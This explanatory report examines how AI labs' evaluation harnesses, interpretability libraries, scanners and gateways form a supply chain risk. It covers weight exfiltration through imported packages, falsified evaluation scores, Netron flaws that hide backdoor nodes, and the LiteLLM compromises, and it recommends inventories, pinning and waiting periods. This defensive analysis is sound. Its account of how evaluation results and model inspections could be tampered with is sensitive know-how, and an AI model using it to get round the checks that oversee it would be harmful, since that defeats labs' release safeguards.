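# Safety and Interpretability Tools as a Supply Chain Risk at AI Labs

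## Why safety tools can reach model weights

A supply chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target already trusts. AI labs trust their safety tools, meaning the software and supporting services they use to evaluate, inspect, scan or audit their models. Outsiders write much of this software. Some of it runs on machines that hold model weights, and some produces the scores a lab uses to decide whether to release a model. Malicious code in these tools could help someone copy a model or make a dangerous one look safe.

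How likely either prospect is at a given lab depends on which programs run on which machines, whose accounts they run under, and which passwords they can access.

### Weights and activations

A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, counts every parameter a model learns in training as part of the weights, and calls them a developer's "crown jewels" because they are expensive to produce but cheap to use. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief needs computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief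 also needs to know the model's architecture, which is how the numbers are arranged, but it may be possible to work that out from the weights. The lab can then neither monitor nor restrict what the thief does with the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, add that access to weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Activations are the intermediate results a model computes as it processes a prompt. The model turns the text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which combines its input with its own weights and passes on the result. Unlike weights, activations change with every prompt. A copy of them is not a copy of the model, but researchers want them because they show what the model is doing as it runs.

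Saved activations also take up a lot of storage. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes saving the activations of a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights, over 3 billion tokens of text. Compressed, the activations filled about 33 terabytes. The model's weights, at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make their theft easier to notice. That is probably true on most corporate networks, but less clearly so on a network where researchers move tens of terabytes overnight.

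### The tools and their dependencies

An evaluation harness gives a model test tasks, scores the answers and records the results. *Inspect*, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a dataset of questions with target answers, a solver that puts each question to the model, and a scorer that grades the answers. In the introductory example, the questions are about what people in a very short story believe, and a language model grades the answers because they are too wordy for simple matching. The harness then writes a log to a folder on the disk.

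An interpretability tool reads or changes a model's activations to study how the model works. TransformerLens, a Python library for this, can load more than 9,000 openly available models. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic because he was frustrated with the open-source tools available, and he based its core features on Anthropic's in-house tool.

Code also flows the other way. In 2025, Anthropic collaborated with an outside group, Decode Research, to release an open-source library for tracing the steps a model takes towards an output. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire counted frontier labs and other safety institutes among the more than 50 contributors to Inspect in 2024, and introduced a package of dozens of ready-made evaluations to which anyone could propose additions.

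Developers usually download such a tool from a package registry, a public service that hosts software packages. The main one for Python is PyPI. Installing the tool also installs its dependencies, which are the outside software it needs to run and whatever that software needs in turn. depscope's *sae-lens*, a page of package metadata, lists 14 direct dependencies for SAELens, a Decode Research library that helps split activations into more readable components. They include TransformerLens and a plotting library called plotly.

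Indirect dependencies are harder to keep track of. For *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), researchers rewrote a set of popular Python libraries to need only Python itself, which removed 88 indirect packages linked to 128 different PyPI accounts. Users of the original libraries were trusting the owners of all those accounts, most likely without knowing it.

Often an automated build pipeline, rather than a person, installs these tools. The pipeline fetches dependencies, then assembles and tests software. According to NHIMG, a group that works on machine identities, pipeline jobs often have broad access to source code, package registries and secrets. These secrets are mostly credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a system and grant access.

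### One interpretability run, step by step

A researcher wants to see what happens inside GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, when it reads a sentence. She starts Python, which the operating system runs as a process, a running program with its own memory and the permissions of her user account. Her script imports TransformerLens and a plotting library.

TransformerLens loads a model's weights into the memory of the process it runs in. For some restricted models, it also needs an access token from Hugging Face, the site that hosts them. The token is stored in an environment variable, a named value that the process can read.

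Next, the library attaches to the model's layers by placing "hook points" at named positions, as described in TransformerLens' *The Hook System*. A hook point passes its input along unchanged until the researcher registers a function there. Her function can copy, edit or replace the activation. She then runs her sentence through the model, and the library returns the model's output and a dictionary of all the activations, or a subset if she asked for one. She analyzes the activations, draws a chart and saves the results to a file.

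Safety tools can reach a model's weights without any special step because the weights are already in memory. TransformerLens, for example, was built to give access to a model's activations. According to its source code, ordinary model software makes it "fairly easy" to extract the weights but much harder to get at the activations.

A frontier model is too big for one notebook on one machine, so a lab needs a more elaborate setup. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the one Anthropic used at the time. A server loaded the stored model, with one process per GPU. Researchers connected to it from their notebooks and sent it small Python functions in a variant of pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. The server ran each function at a chosen point in the model's layers and kept whatever the function saved so that the researcher could retrieve it.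 Another call returned any named block of weights, though this was only a convenience because researchers could also download the weights directly from storage.

It would be safer to run research code away from the model and send it the activations, though speed is the main obstacle. Elhage and colleagues give the example of finding the ten pieces of text, out of possibly millions, that activate each neuron most. A function running beside the model can update each neuron's top ten as the model processes the text. Sending every activation to the researcher instead would be orders of magnitude slower.

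Newer tools run just as close to the model's weights. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin in a UK government code repository, runs inside vLLM, an engine for running large models quickly. It copies the requested activations into main memory and returns them with the model's answer. In its developers' benchmark, extracting activations slowed the engine by only about 20%. The job finished roughly eight times faster than with a standard library, so few researchers are likely to give up the plugin without a good reason.

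### What an imported package inherits

According to the Python documentation's *The import system*, an import statement searches for the named module, then binds the result to a name. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes how, the first time a script imports a module, Python also executes the module's top-level code, the start-up code of the package around it, and the same for anything that those import in turn. This code can read files, use the network, start other processes and reach credentials before the script calls any function from the package.

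A library's code runs with the permissions of the process that loads it. Operating systems normally grant those permissions according to the user account that started the process, and do not track which library an instruction came from. Python does not separate libraries within a process either. According to Python Security, a set of notes on the language's security model, an attacker who can execute arbitrary Python code "basically gets a full access to the system". This is slightly overstated, because the operating system still limits the process to its user's permissions, but it is correct within those limits. The same notes advise against building a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what code can reach) within Python, and recommend running Python inside one instead.

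Even then, one sandbox around the whole process treats all the code in it alike. *Threadbox* (2025), a paper on sandboxing individual functions, points out that each part of such a program receives every permission that any part needs. This includes the compiled libraries that Python machine learning relies on heavily. *Unsafe Impedance* (2024) explains that a compiled library works in the memory space of the Python process that loads it.

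The plotting library in the GPT-2 run needs only a few columns of numbers and somewhere to put a picture, but it can also read the researcher's environment variables and every file that her account can open, and it runs in the same memory as the weights. No evidence here suggests that plotly or any other plotting library abuses this access, but if somebody took over a maintainer's account and published a malicious version, nothing in this setup would stop it from doing so.

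Moving the plotting elsewhere helps only if the new location has less access to the weights. With a server like Garcon, the researcher's notebook draws the charts. The notebook doesn't hold the weights in memory, but it has an open connection to a server that returns them on request. To steal the weights, an attacker must also get them out of the lab, and one who can read 2 terabytes may have no way to send them.

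Chen and Li confirmed 1,429 import-related bugs in the histories of ordinary Python projects. Two thirds were circular imports, where modules depend on each other in a loop, and 97.6% of the bugs that struck during start-up just stopped or disrupted the program. The vulnerabilities in published security advisories were more serious. Of the 20 that import itself set off, 18 were rated High or Critical, and 14 let an attacker run arbitrary code. These figures are good evidence that import is powerful, but they don't show how often attackers use it, because advisories lean towards serious cases and Chen and Li deliberately left out malicious packages.

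### Theft and tampering

The first harm is weight exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of the lab's systems. The second is altering evaluation results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists model theft and manipulation separately among the threats to remote external evaluations. Much of the best-known work covers only the first harm. RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry, and treated model integrity as important but out of scope.

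*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, lists potential attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals seeking money to well-funded nation-state operations. A rival developer would also have a motive, since stealing the weights would save it years of work.

The motives for tampering rest more on inference. Someone who had planted a hidden behaviour in a model would want the tests to miss it. A government might want a flawed model to be widely used abroad. An employee whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to prefer a passing score. Tlaie and Farrell argue that commercial priorities already constrain internal reviews, even when nobody breaks in. A competitor might want a failing score to delay the launch.

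Theft and tampering also require different access. A thief has to read the whole model and move it off the network. A tamperer may only need to change one number in a log or one target answer in a dataset, which doesn't require an outbound connection. Disconnecting a machine from the internet is therefore a strong measure against theft, but a malicious package already on the machine can still alter scores.

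Interpretability tools pose a further difficulty because researchers routinely use them to alter a model's computation. A function that replaces an activation could be an intended experiment, sabotage, or an accident, and anyone investigating an odd result has to determine which. In TransformerLens, for example, temporary hooks that a user adds by hand stay in place until the user removes them, so they can affect later runs, according to its developers.

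### Tools that only call the model

Some safety tools have no access to the weights. A harness can send prompts through an API to a model running on other machines and receive only text. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF* that commercial APIs do not give researchers activations. An attacker who gets a malicious dependency into such a harness can steal the API key, the test questions and the transcripts, and can change the scores, but does not get the weights. The attacker can also use the key to query the model as the lab, which matters a good deal if the model is not yet public.

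White-box access means access to a model's weights or activations as well as its inputs and outputs. Tlaie and Farrell divide access more finely. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. What they call de facto white-box access lets an evaluator run arbitrary processes on the model without copying its parameters. They reserve the term "white-box access" for full access.

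Tools can't be sorted into these categories by name, because one tool can be configured in several ways, and each configuration is effectively a different tool for risk assessment. UK AISI's *Model Providers* documents that Inspect can call OpenAI or Anthropic with a key, load weights itself through Hugging Face's software, or use a model that TransformerLens has already loaded. One optional setting adds activations to the output.

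Packages in an evaluation harness may be able to read model weights even if the harness never loads them. Inspect, for example, can start a local vLLM server and send it requests, so only the server process holds the weights. But the server runs under the same account as the harness, and if that account can open the weight files, so can every package in the harness.

Design choices matter most in the middle of the scale. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a system in which the researcher's computer never stores the model. The system converts her experiment into a graph of operations in a plain data format and sends it to a shared server, which runs the operations on the model and returns the values she marked for saving. This is more restrictive than Garcon, which accepted arbitrary Python functions, but the permitted operations still include changing weights and running training loops.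 The data that a malicious package on her computer could obtain depends on what the server is configured to return.

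## Listing the tools and what each can reach

A lab can only secure the safety tools it knows it is running, so it needs an inventory. Each configuration of a tool should have its own row, which records whether the tool can read weights, which credentials it has, where it can send data, whether it runs code from other sources, and whether its output affects a decision to release a model. The first three mostly affect the risk of theft and the last mostly affects the risk of tampering, while running outside code increases both risks.

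The table lists what seven classes of tool can typically reach. Most entries come from the projects' own documentation, but a lab should check them against its own machines.

| Class of tool | Can it read weights? | Credentials it holds | Where it can send data | Does it run other outside code? | Does its output affect release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harness (Inspect) | If it loads the model itself, or its account can open the weight files | Model API keys, sometimes cloud and storage credentials | Model providers, Hugging Face, log storage, anywhere else its process can connect | Yes: evaluations, extensions, code the tested model writes | Yes, directly |
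| Interpretability library (TransformerLens, SAELens, NNsight) | Yes, if the model runs in the same process; NNsight can also use a remote model | Hugging Face token, plus any other key in the environment | Hugging Face, experiment trackers, anywhere else its process can connect | Yes: many dependencies, researchers' own functions | Sometimes |
| Model scanner, which sends a model hostile prompts (garak) | Only if it tests a local model | A key for each remote model it tests | The tested models, logging systems | Yes: test prompts and plugins from contributors | Yes, if the lab counts successful attacks |
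| Model viewer, which draws a diagram of a model file (Netron) | Yes, in any file the user opens | None of its own | Whatever the user's computer can reach | Not by design | If a reviewer relies on the diagram |
| Experiment tracker, which records the settings and results of runs (Weights & Biases, MLflow) | If its client runs beside the weights, or the lab stores models in it | Its own key; the server may hold storage credentials | The tracking server, which may belong to a vendor | Little beyond its dependencies | If people read the results there |
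| Gateway, which routes calls to models (LiteLLM) | Not normally | Keys for every provider it calls | Those providers | Little beyond its dependencies | Yes, since every answer passes through it |
| Package proxy, which stores packages for other machines (Artifactory, Nexus) | No | Registry credentials | Public registries, if it fetches packages on request | It supplies outside code but does not normally run it | Indirectly, through the tools it supplies |

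### Harnesses, libraries and scanners

Inspect deserves particular care because so many evaluators depend on it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research dropped its in-house evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and an engineer at METR, another independent evaluator, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. A single malicious release of Inspect could therefore reach several of the organisations that test frontier models.

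Inspect often needs only an API key, but to call Claude through Amazon Bedrock, it uses the standard AWS credentials of whoever runs it, according to UK AISI's documentation. Depending on how the lab has set up its AWS account, those credentials could also give access to the storage where it keeps model weights. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Inspect also accepts a dedicated Bedrock key, which works in only one region. An inventory that lists only "AWS access" would not distinguish between the two types of credentials.

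Logging can add to the access a tool needs. According to a changelog on Safety CLI, a package-security site, Inspect creates an Amazon S3 bucket for its logs if the bucket doesn't exist yet. Creating a bucket requires more permissions than writing to one, so a lab can give Inspect fewer permissions by creating the bucket in advance.

The column on sending data is easy to get wrong for a tool like Inspect, which can run a tested model's commands in a sandbox. The configuration Inspect generates by default gives that sandbox no network access, but Inspect itself "sits outside of the sandbox and sends commands into it". Custom tools, agents and scorers also run in the main evaluation process, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, they may be able to reach the internet whatever the sandbox's settings. If someone writes "nowhere" in the inventory because the configuration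 file contains "network: none", that entry covers only the model's commands and leaves out the harness.

Inspect also runs a lot of outside code by design. According to Socket's *inspect-ai*, other Python packages can extend it, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* includes sandboxes from Meridian Labs and the Vector Institute alongside the institute's own. An extension may not appear in the researcher's script. For example, *vLLM-Lens*, the plugin that extracts activations from a fast model server, registers itself with both the server and Inspect.

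Some outside inputs are not Python packages. Inspect's default sandbox starts from a container image, a ready-made set of files for an isolated environment. The image's publisher can publish a new version under the same name at any time. Inspect's introductory benchmark downloads its questions from Hugging Face. Whoever controls the questions or the grading model can affect the score, so both belong in the inventory.

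Interpretability libraries are starting to produce output that looks more like evaluation results. *vLLM-Lens* gives an example of an Inspect scorer that reads activations to detect lying. If a lab used a scorer like that before a release, a library it had classified as a research tool would be producing evidence for the release decision.

With garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, access depends on the target. NVIDIA lists support for local models as well as for remote APIs. A lab that uses garak both ways needs two rows. (People also use "model scanner" for programs such as picklescan, which look for malicious code in model files and have a different job.)

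### Shared services

Experiment trackers are easy to overlook because they can be installed as dependencies of other tools. TransformerLens, for example, requires wandb, the client for Weights & Biases. The client is designed to send data from the researcher's process to a server. If the lab opens its firewall for the client, it creates a route out of a process that may hold model weights.

A gateway relays requests from researchers to the companies whose models they use. The UK AI Security Institute runs one as part of its evaluation platform, to audit calls and control costs. With LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, the provider's key can stay on the gateway while each researcher gets a separate key, which the operator can limit to certain models. That is safer than copying the provider's key to every notebook, but it also makes the gateway a much better target, because it holds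 all the keys and every prompt and answer passes through it.

The gateway also determines which model a researcher is testing. Its operator chooses the names that researchers type, which may not match the provider's names. UK AISI gives the example of a codename for an unreleased model. Inspect uses a list supplied by the gateway to identify the model behind each name. If the list is wrong, or somebody has tampered with the routing, a log could list one model's score under another model's name.

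Package proxies are less obviously dangerous, since they never need access to a model. In *Agent Sandboxing*, OpenHands, which makes software for AI agents, recommends that organisations copy only the packages they need to an internal server and give agents no other network route out. This reduces outbound traffic from the machines that hold model weights. But the proxy supplies code to all of those machines, so an attacker who could replace packages on it would have a good way into them.

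### The 0DIN AI Scanner flaw

The 0DIN AI Scanner is a web application from Mozilla's AI security team. It runs garak against a lab's models and tracks how often the attacks succeed. According to 0DIN, the scanner stores an API key for each model it tests, can serve several organisations from one installation, and can test chat websites as well as APIs.

The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-41512 in the public catalogue of software flaws, was in the part of the scanner that controls a web browser. The CVE Program's official record, *Remote code execution via JavaScript injection in `BrowserAutomation::PlaywrightService`* (2026), rates its severity 9.9 out of 10. The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 until the fix in 1.4.1. Security Point Break's *Critical AI Red-Team Scanner Flaw Revives an Old Security Lesson* (2026) explains that any logged-in user could run code inside the application's container.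 From there, the user could steal database passwords, encryption keys and API keys, and possibly reach other organisations' data.

garak was not the faulty part. A lab that ran garak on its own did not have this flaw, while a lab that ran the 0DIN scanner but wrote "garak" in its inventory might have read the advisory and concluded that it had nothing to fix.

0DIN released the scanner as open source in March 2026, and vuln.today's *0Din Scanner* dates the fixed version to 13 April. Public disclosure followed on 8 May, so labs that updated promptly had the fix before most attackers would have heard of the problem.

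It is less clear whether anyone used the flaw. Security Point Break mentions reports that attackers did, but gives no source for them. On the day the flaw was disclosed, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded only a proof of concept. CISA's record is better evidence, though it can't rule out later attacks.

For a lab, the main danger was to its API keys and scan results. An attacker who took over the scanner could have gained the lab's access to unreleased models, and probably the ability to change the recorded attack success rates. Taking over the scanner would not by itself have given them the weights, because it normally calls models through an API.

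### The Netron flaws

Netron shows a model file as a diagram in which each node is one operation. In August 2026, the security company HiddenLayer disclosed three flaws in it, CVE-2026-79718 to CVE-2026-79720. According to HiddenLayer's *Netron Vulnerability Report* (2026), Netron displayed some text from a model file without first making it safe. A malicious file could therefore change what appeared on screen when the user clicked a node. The flaws affected all versions up to 9.1.2, and version 9.1.3 fixes them.

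An attacker could use the flaws in Netron to hide nodes from the person inspecting the model, or to probe the local network from that person's computer. The attacker might also take over the computer by combining these flaws with a known one in the browser software that Netron's desktop version includes. vuln.today's *Netron* found no public exploit for CVE-2026-79720, the one flaw it describes in detail.

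HiddenLayer gave the flaws a severity of 6.8 out of 10, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3747* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, gives 5.0 on an older version of the same scale. These scores probably understate the problem for a safety team. HiddenLayer scored the effect on the integrity of data in Netron as none, although the first consequence its advisory lists is that an attacker can conceal a backdoor. Concealment is the most serious failure for a reviewer who opened the file to look for hidden additions.

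### Advisories for the other tools

The package index DepScope shows no known vulnerabilities for TransformerLens 3.1.0 (as of 30 April 2026) or for SAELens 6.43.0. A web search found no published advisory for Inspect, but this is weak evidence. Before relying on Inspect or NNsight, a lab should check an advisory database for the exact version it runs.

Even a clean result there would prove little. The OSV entry for Netron covers more than 120 releases but does not identify when the flaws first appeared, so some of the oldest releases may not have had them. Still, anyone who looked up these flaws before 27 August would have found nothing. TransformerLens and SAELens each get fewer than 20,000 downloads a week, which is small for Python packages, and few people may have searched them for flaws. An advisory also deals with a mistake in a particular version, so it offers no assurance about what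 a maintainer, or someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, will publish next.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to use SAELens to study the activations of one of her lab's models. SAELens has 14 direct dependencies, one of which is TransformerLens. DepScope's *transformer-lens* lists 22 requirements for TransformerLens 3.1.0, but numpy appears twice, so there are 21 different packages. Three of them (datasets, transformers and typing-extensions) are already among SAELens's 14. That leaves 18 new ones:

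14 direct + 18 indirect = 32 packages

This is a rough count, and the true total is probably much higher. Some of the 32 may be optional, which would lower the total, but the count covers only two levels, and packages such as PyTorch and wandb have dependencies of their own.

In this hypothetical lab, the job runs under the researcher's own account, so every package it imports has the same access she does. One of SAELens's dependencies, python-dotenv, can load keys from a settings file into the environment. If she keeps all her keys in one file, a job that needs none of them could still load them all.

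What the job really needs is one model, one dataset and somewhere to save its results:

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every model the researcher can open | One model, read-only |
| Other files | Her home folder and the team's shared results | One dataset, read-only, and one output folder |
| Hugging Face token | Can download and upload | None; she copies the dataset in beforehand |
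| Cloud credentials | Everything her account can use | None |
| Tracker key | Can send data to the tracking server | None; the job saves results to a file |
| Network | Open internet | None; an administrator installs packages beforehand |

This means she has to prepare the data in advance and can't watch live charts on the tracker. But a malicious package could reach only one model instead of dozens, and it would have no credentials to steal and no direct way to send anything out. It could still read that model and falsify the results, because the job can't run without access to both.

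None of these changes removes a package. Uninstalling wandb might break TransformerLens, which lists it as a requirement, but wandb can't send data anywhere without a key or a network connection. Inspect, however, imports a model provider's package only when someone uses that provider, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs*, so a lab that calls one provider can leave out the packages for the others.

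The count of 32 will also go out of date. Ecosyste.ms' *transformer-lens* lists the requirements for an older release, 1.16.0, and most of them set only a minimum version, such as wandb 0.13.5 or later, or no version at all. So two researchers who install the same release of TransformerLens a month apart may get different versions of its dependencies.

A lab should build its inventory from the packages installed on each machine, not from the published requirements. The University of Maryland, Baltimore has such a list for a secure research environment, with exact versions for packages such as wandb and PyTorch. For TransformerLens, however, the list has no version number, only the location of the temporary folder it was installed from. If someone found a flaw in TransformerLens, the university could not tell from the list alone whether that copy had it.

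## Choosing and installing packages

Newer versions of a tool's dependencies are usually better than the old ones, but occasionally an attacker wrote part of the code.

In one well-documented example, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that relays calls to AI companies' models, in March 2026 and again in October. The two attacks took different routes, so some controls that would have stopped the first would not have stopped the second.

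### March 2026: from Trivy to LiteLLM

The March attack started with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that checks software for known flaws and that many projects run automatically in their build pipelines. According to Akamai (2026), the attackers used an access token they had stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured workflow on GitHub, which hosts Trivy's code. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, traces the whole attack chain to one credential that its owners had replaced but not fully revoked.

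On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected existing version labels to their own code, including 76 of the 77 labels on one of Trivy's GitHub plug-ins and all seven on another, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). A pipeline set to use an old, trusted version therefore got the attackers' code, which collected credentials from the build machine.

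On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an API token exposed through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline ran. The attackers appear to have uploaded the versions directly, bypassing the official release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) found no malicious code in the project's main source code, so reading that code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack.

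LiteLLM had added the scanner to make its releases safer. Trend Micro concludes that security tools in a build pipeline have the same access as the tools that publish the software.

Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials, database logins and the keys people use to log in to other machines. The first ran only when a program used LiteLLM's gateway component. The second, which the attackers uploaded 13 minutes later, ran whenever Python started on the machine, so it could steal keys from a researcher who never imported LiteLLM and had forgotten it was installed as a dependency of another package.

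Luck played a large part in the discovery. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, a mistake in the malware used up the memory on a developer's machine and froze it, and he traced the problem to LiteLLM. He published his findings in FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first report to reach PyPI. The attackers also controlled a GitHub account with power over the project. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, they used it to close the public discussion of the attack and make 70 private repositories public.

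LiteLLM removed the packages, replaced its maintainers' credentials and brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate. It published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March. Australian police later charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the campaign.

### How long it lasted and how many it reached

The sources disagree about how long the March versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, but also cites the security company Sonatype's estimate of at least two hours. lilMONSTER, a security guide for small businesses, gives 2 hours 32 minutes, which it attributes to PyPI. LiteLLM told people to check any installation made before 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

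A lab deciding whether it was affected should use the longest of these. Checking a few extra machines takes little effort, and a copy of the package stored inside the lab could have remained available after the PyPI copy was gone.

Estimates of the damage came in August. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock, a cybercrime research company, found an archive of 433,909 files. These included 118,829 sets of data from build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. The second figure probably isn't a count of pipelines, because it is very close to the number of files in the archive and SOCRadar describes it as files.

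Corgea (2026) stresses that the counts are reconstructions of what the attackers could have taken, and that many of the organisations probably lost their data earlier, through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. It is fair to conclude that the campaign exposed credentials at more than 2,000 organisations, but it is not known how many of them were exposed through LiteLLM.

### October 2026: LiteLLM again

The second attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). The file contained the master key to an experimental internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

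An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days later. The agent system needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, but the one it held belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had unrestricted permissions. The attacker used that token to collect others, including those of two engineers, and to point the release pipeline at a malicious repository.

Normally, a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release. To ship bug fixes faster, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so relaxing it may have made little difference.

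Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23. The container images took until 14:20 because the people with access to them were asleep. A Korean account, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), notes that the affected images included those labelled "latest" and "main-stable", which many users fetch by default. The official image had been safe in March.

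Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz, a cloud security company, estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz thought this matched a known fraud in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by the time Martin wrote.

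Both attacks targeted credentials, so the danger to model weights was indirect. But stolen cloud credentials, such as the AWS ones that Inspect can use, may also give access to a lab's stored weights. An attacker who wanted only free computing could find those weights, which are far more valuable.

### PyTorch and axios

Attackers can sometimes get malicious code installed without stealing an account. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch, the library that most AI research runs on, had a dependency of the same name for its nightly builds (daily test versions), but hosted it on its own server. Python's installer installed the PyPI copy instead. According to the PyTorch team's notice, anyone who used the installer to get a nightly build for Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received the malicious package, which collected environment variables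 and files from the user's home folder. Stable releases were unaffected. The team renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, attackers used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests. The versions were available for about three hours. OpenAI disclosed in April that one of its build jobs had downloaded and run one of them. The job signed the company's Mac applications, including the ChatGPT desktop app, so it had access to the certificate that macOS uses to check that an application comes from OpenAI.

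OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software. It thought they had probably not obtained the certificate either, partly because of the order of events in the job, but it replaced the certificate anyway. It attributed the incident to the job's configuration, which used a label that could be moved to different code instead of specifying an exact version, and set no minimum age for new packages. A frontier lab had left out two of the easiest controls to add, in a job that held a very valuable credential.

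### The chance of a bad install

Suppose a malicious release is available for two hours on a given day, and one machine installs the package at a random time that day without fixing the version. The chance that it gets the malicious release is

2 / 24 ≈ 8.3%

One machine has good odds. But a lab may install the same package in many places: notebooks, build jobs, and evaluation containers that start from scratch each time. With 50 independent installs, the chance that every one of them misses the window is (22/24)^50, or about 1.3%. The chance that at least one is hit is therefore

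1 − (22/24)^50 ≈ 98.7%

The table repeats the sum for the different exposure times above.

| Time available | One install | 10 installs | 50 installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes (March, according to LiteLLM) | 2.8% | 25% | 76% |
| 1 hour 44 minutes (October, on PyPI) | 7.2% | 53% | 98% |
| 2 hours | 8.3% | 58% | 99% |
| 2 hours 32 minutes (March, highest estimate) | 10.6% | 67% | 99.6% |

So the argument over how long the March versions were available matters less than it seems. A lab with 50 unpinned installs a day could rely on PyPI and LiteLLM only if they removed bad versions much faster still.

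Real installs are neither random nor independent. If a scheduler starts 50 jobs at the same moment, they will all hit the window or all miss it, so the chance of any bad install falls back to 8.3%, but a hit affects all 50 jobs. The expected number of bad installs is about four whether the jobs start together or independently. The time of day matters too. The October release appeared at 4:40 a.m. in California, which was 12:40 p.m. in London. If a London team made all its installs within an eight-hour working day that contained a two-hour window, each install would have a 25% chance of being hit.

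### Pinning

Pinning a dependency means fixing it to one exact version or, better, to a digest, a fingerprint computed from the file. The installer then refuses anything else. A lab that had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version could not have received any of the three malicious releases through a routine install, however many installs it made that day. Pinning protected the official LiteLLM container in March.

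The Trivy attack shows why a digest is safer than a version label. Maintainers who specified a label thought they had pinned the code, but the attackers moved the label to different code. They couldn't have made different code match an existing digest. PyPI is stricter about versions than GitHub is about labels, and according to Willison (2026) it now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. That helps protect older releases, but a digest also protects newer ones.

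The lab has to record the digest before the attack and keep it somewhere the attacker can't change. A package's own list of digests doesn't help, because an attacker who makes the package also makes the list. StepSecurity found, for example, that the malicious file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 was on the package's list with a valid digest.

Pins must also cover indirect dependencies. CryptoSlate cites a count of 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. A researcher could pin every package she chose and still get a malicious version of LiteLLM through one of them. Partial pinning also leaves substantial risk. If a lab pins 45 of its 50 daily installs, there is still a 35% chance that at least one of the other five falls in a two-hour window.

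A lab eventually has to update its pinned versions. If it does so once every 90 days, at a random time, it has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of updating during any particular two-hour window. But if it updates while a malicious version is available, it will pin that version and every machine will install it. Waiting before adopting new releases addresses this risk.

### Waiting before upgrading

A waiting period, or cooldown, is a rule that machines may install a release only after it has been public for a minimum time. A seven-day minimum would have prevented anyone who followed it from installing the malicious versions of LiteLLM or axios, because the registries removed them within hours. It would also have covered the five days of the PyTorch attack, although people who use nightly builds presumably want to install them on the day they are released.

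More generally, if a bad release stays available for *w* days and the lab waits *d* days before installing it, the lab is exposed for *w* − *d* days, or not at all if *d* is larger. Waiting protects least against a bad release that nobody notices. In early 2024, a backdoor sat in public releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool, for about five weeks before an engineer found it. A seven-day wait would still have left a lab exposed for about four of those weeks.

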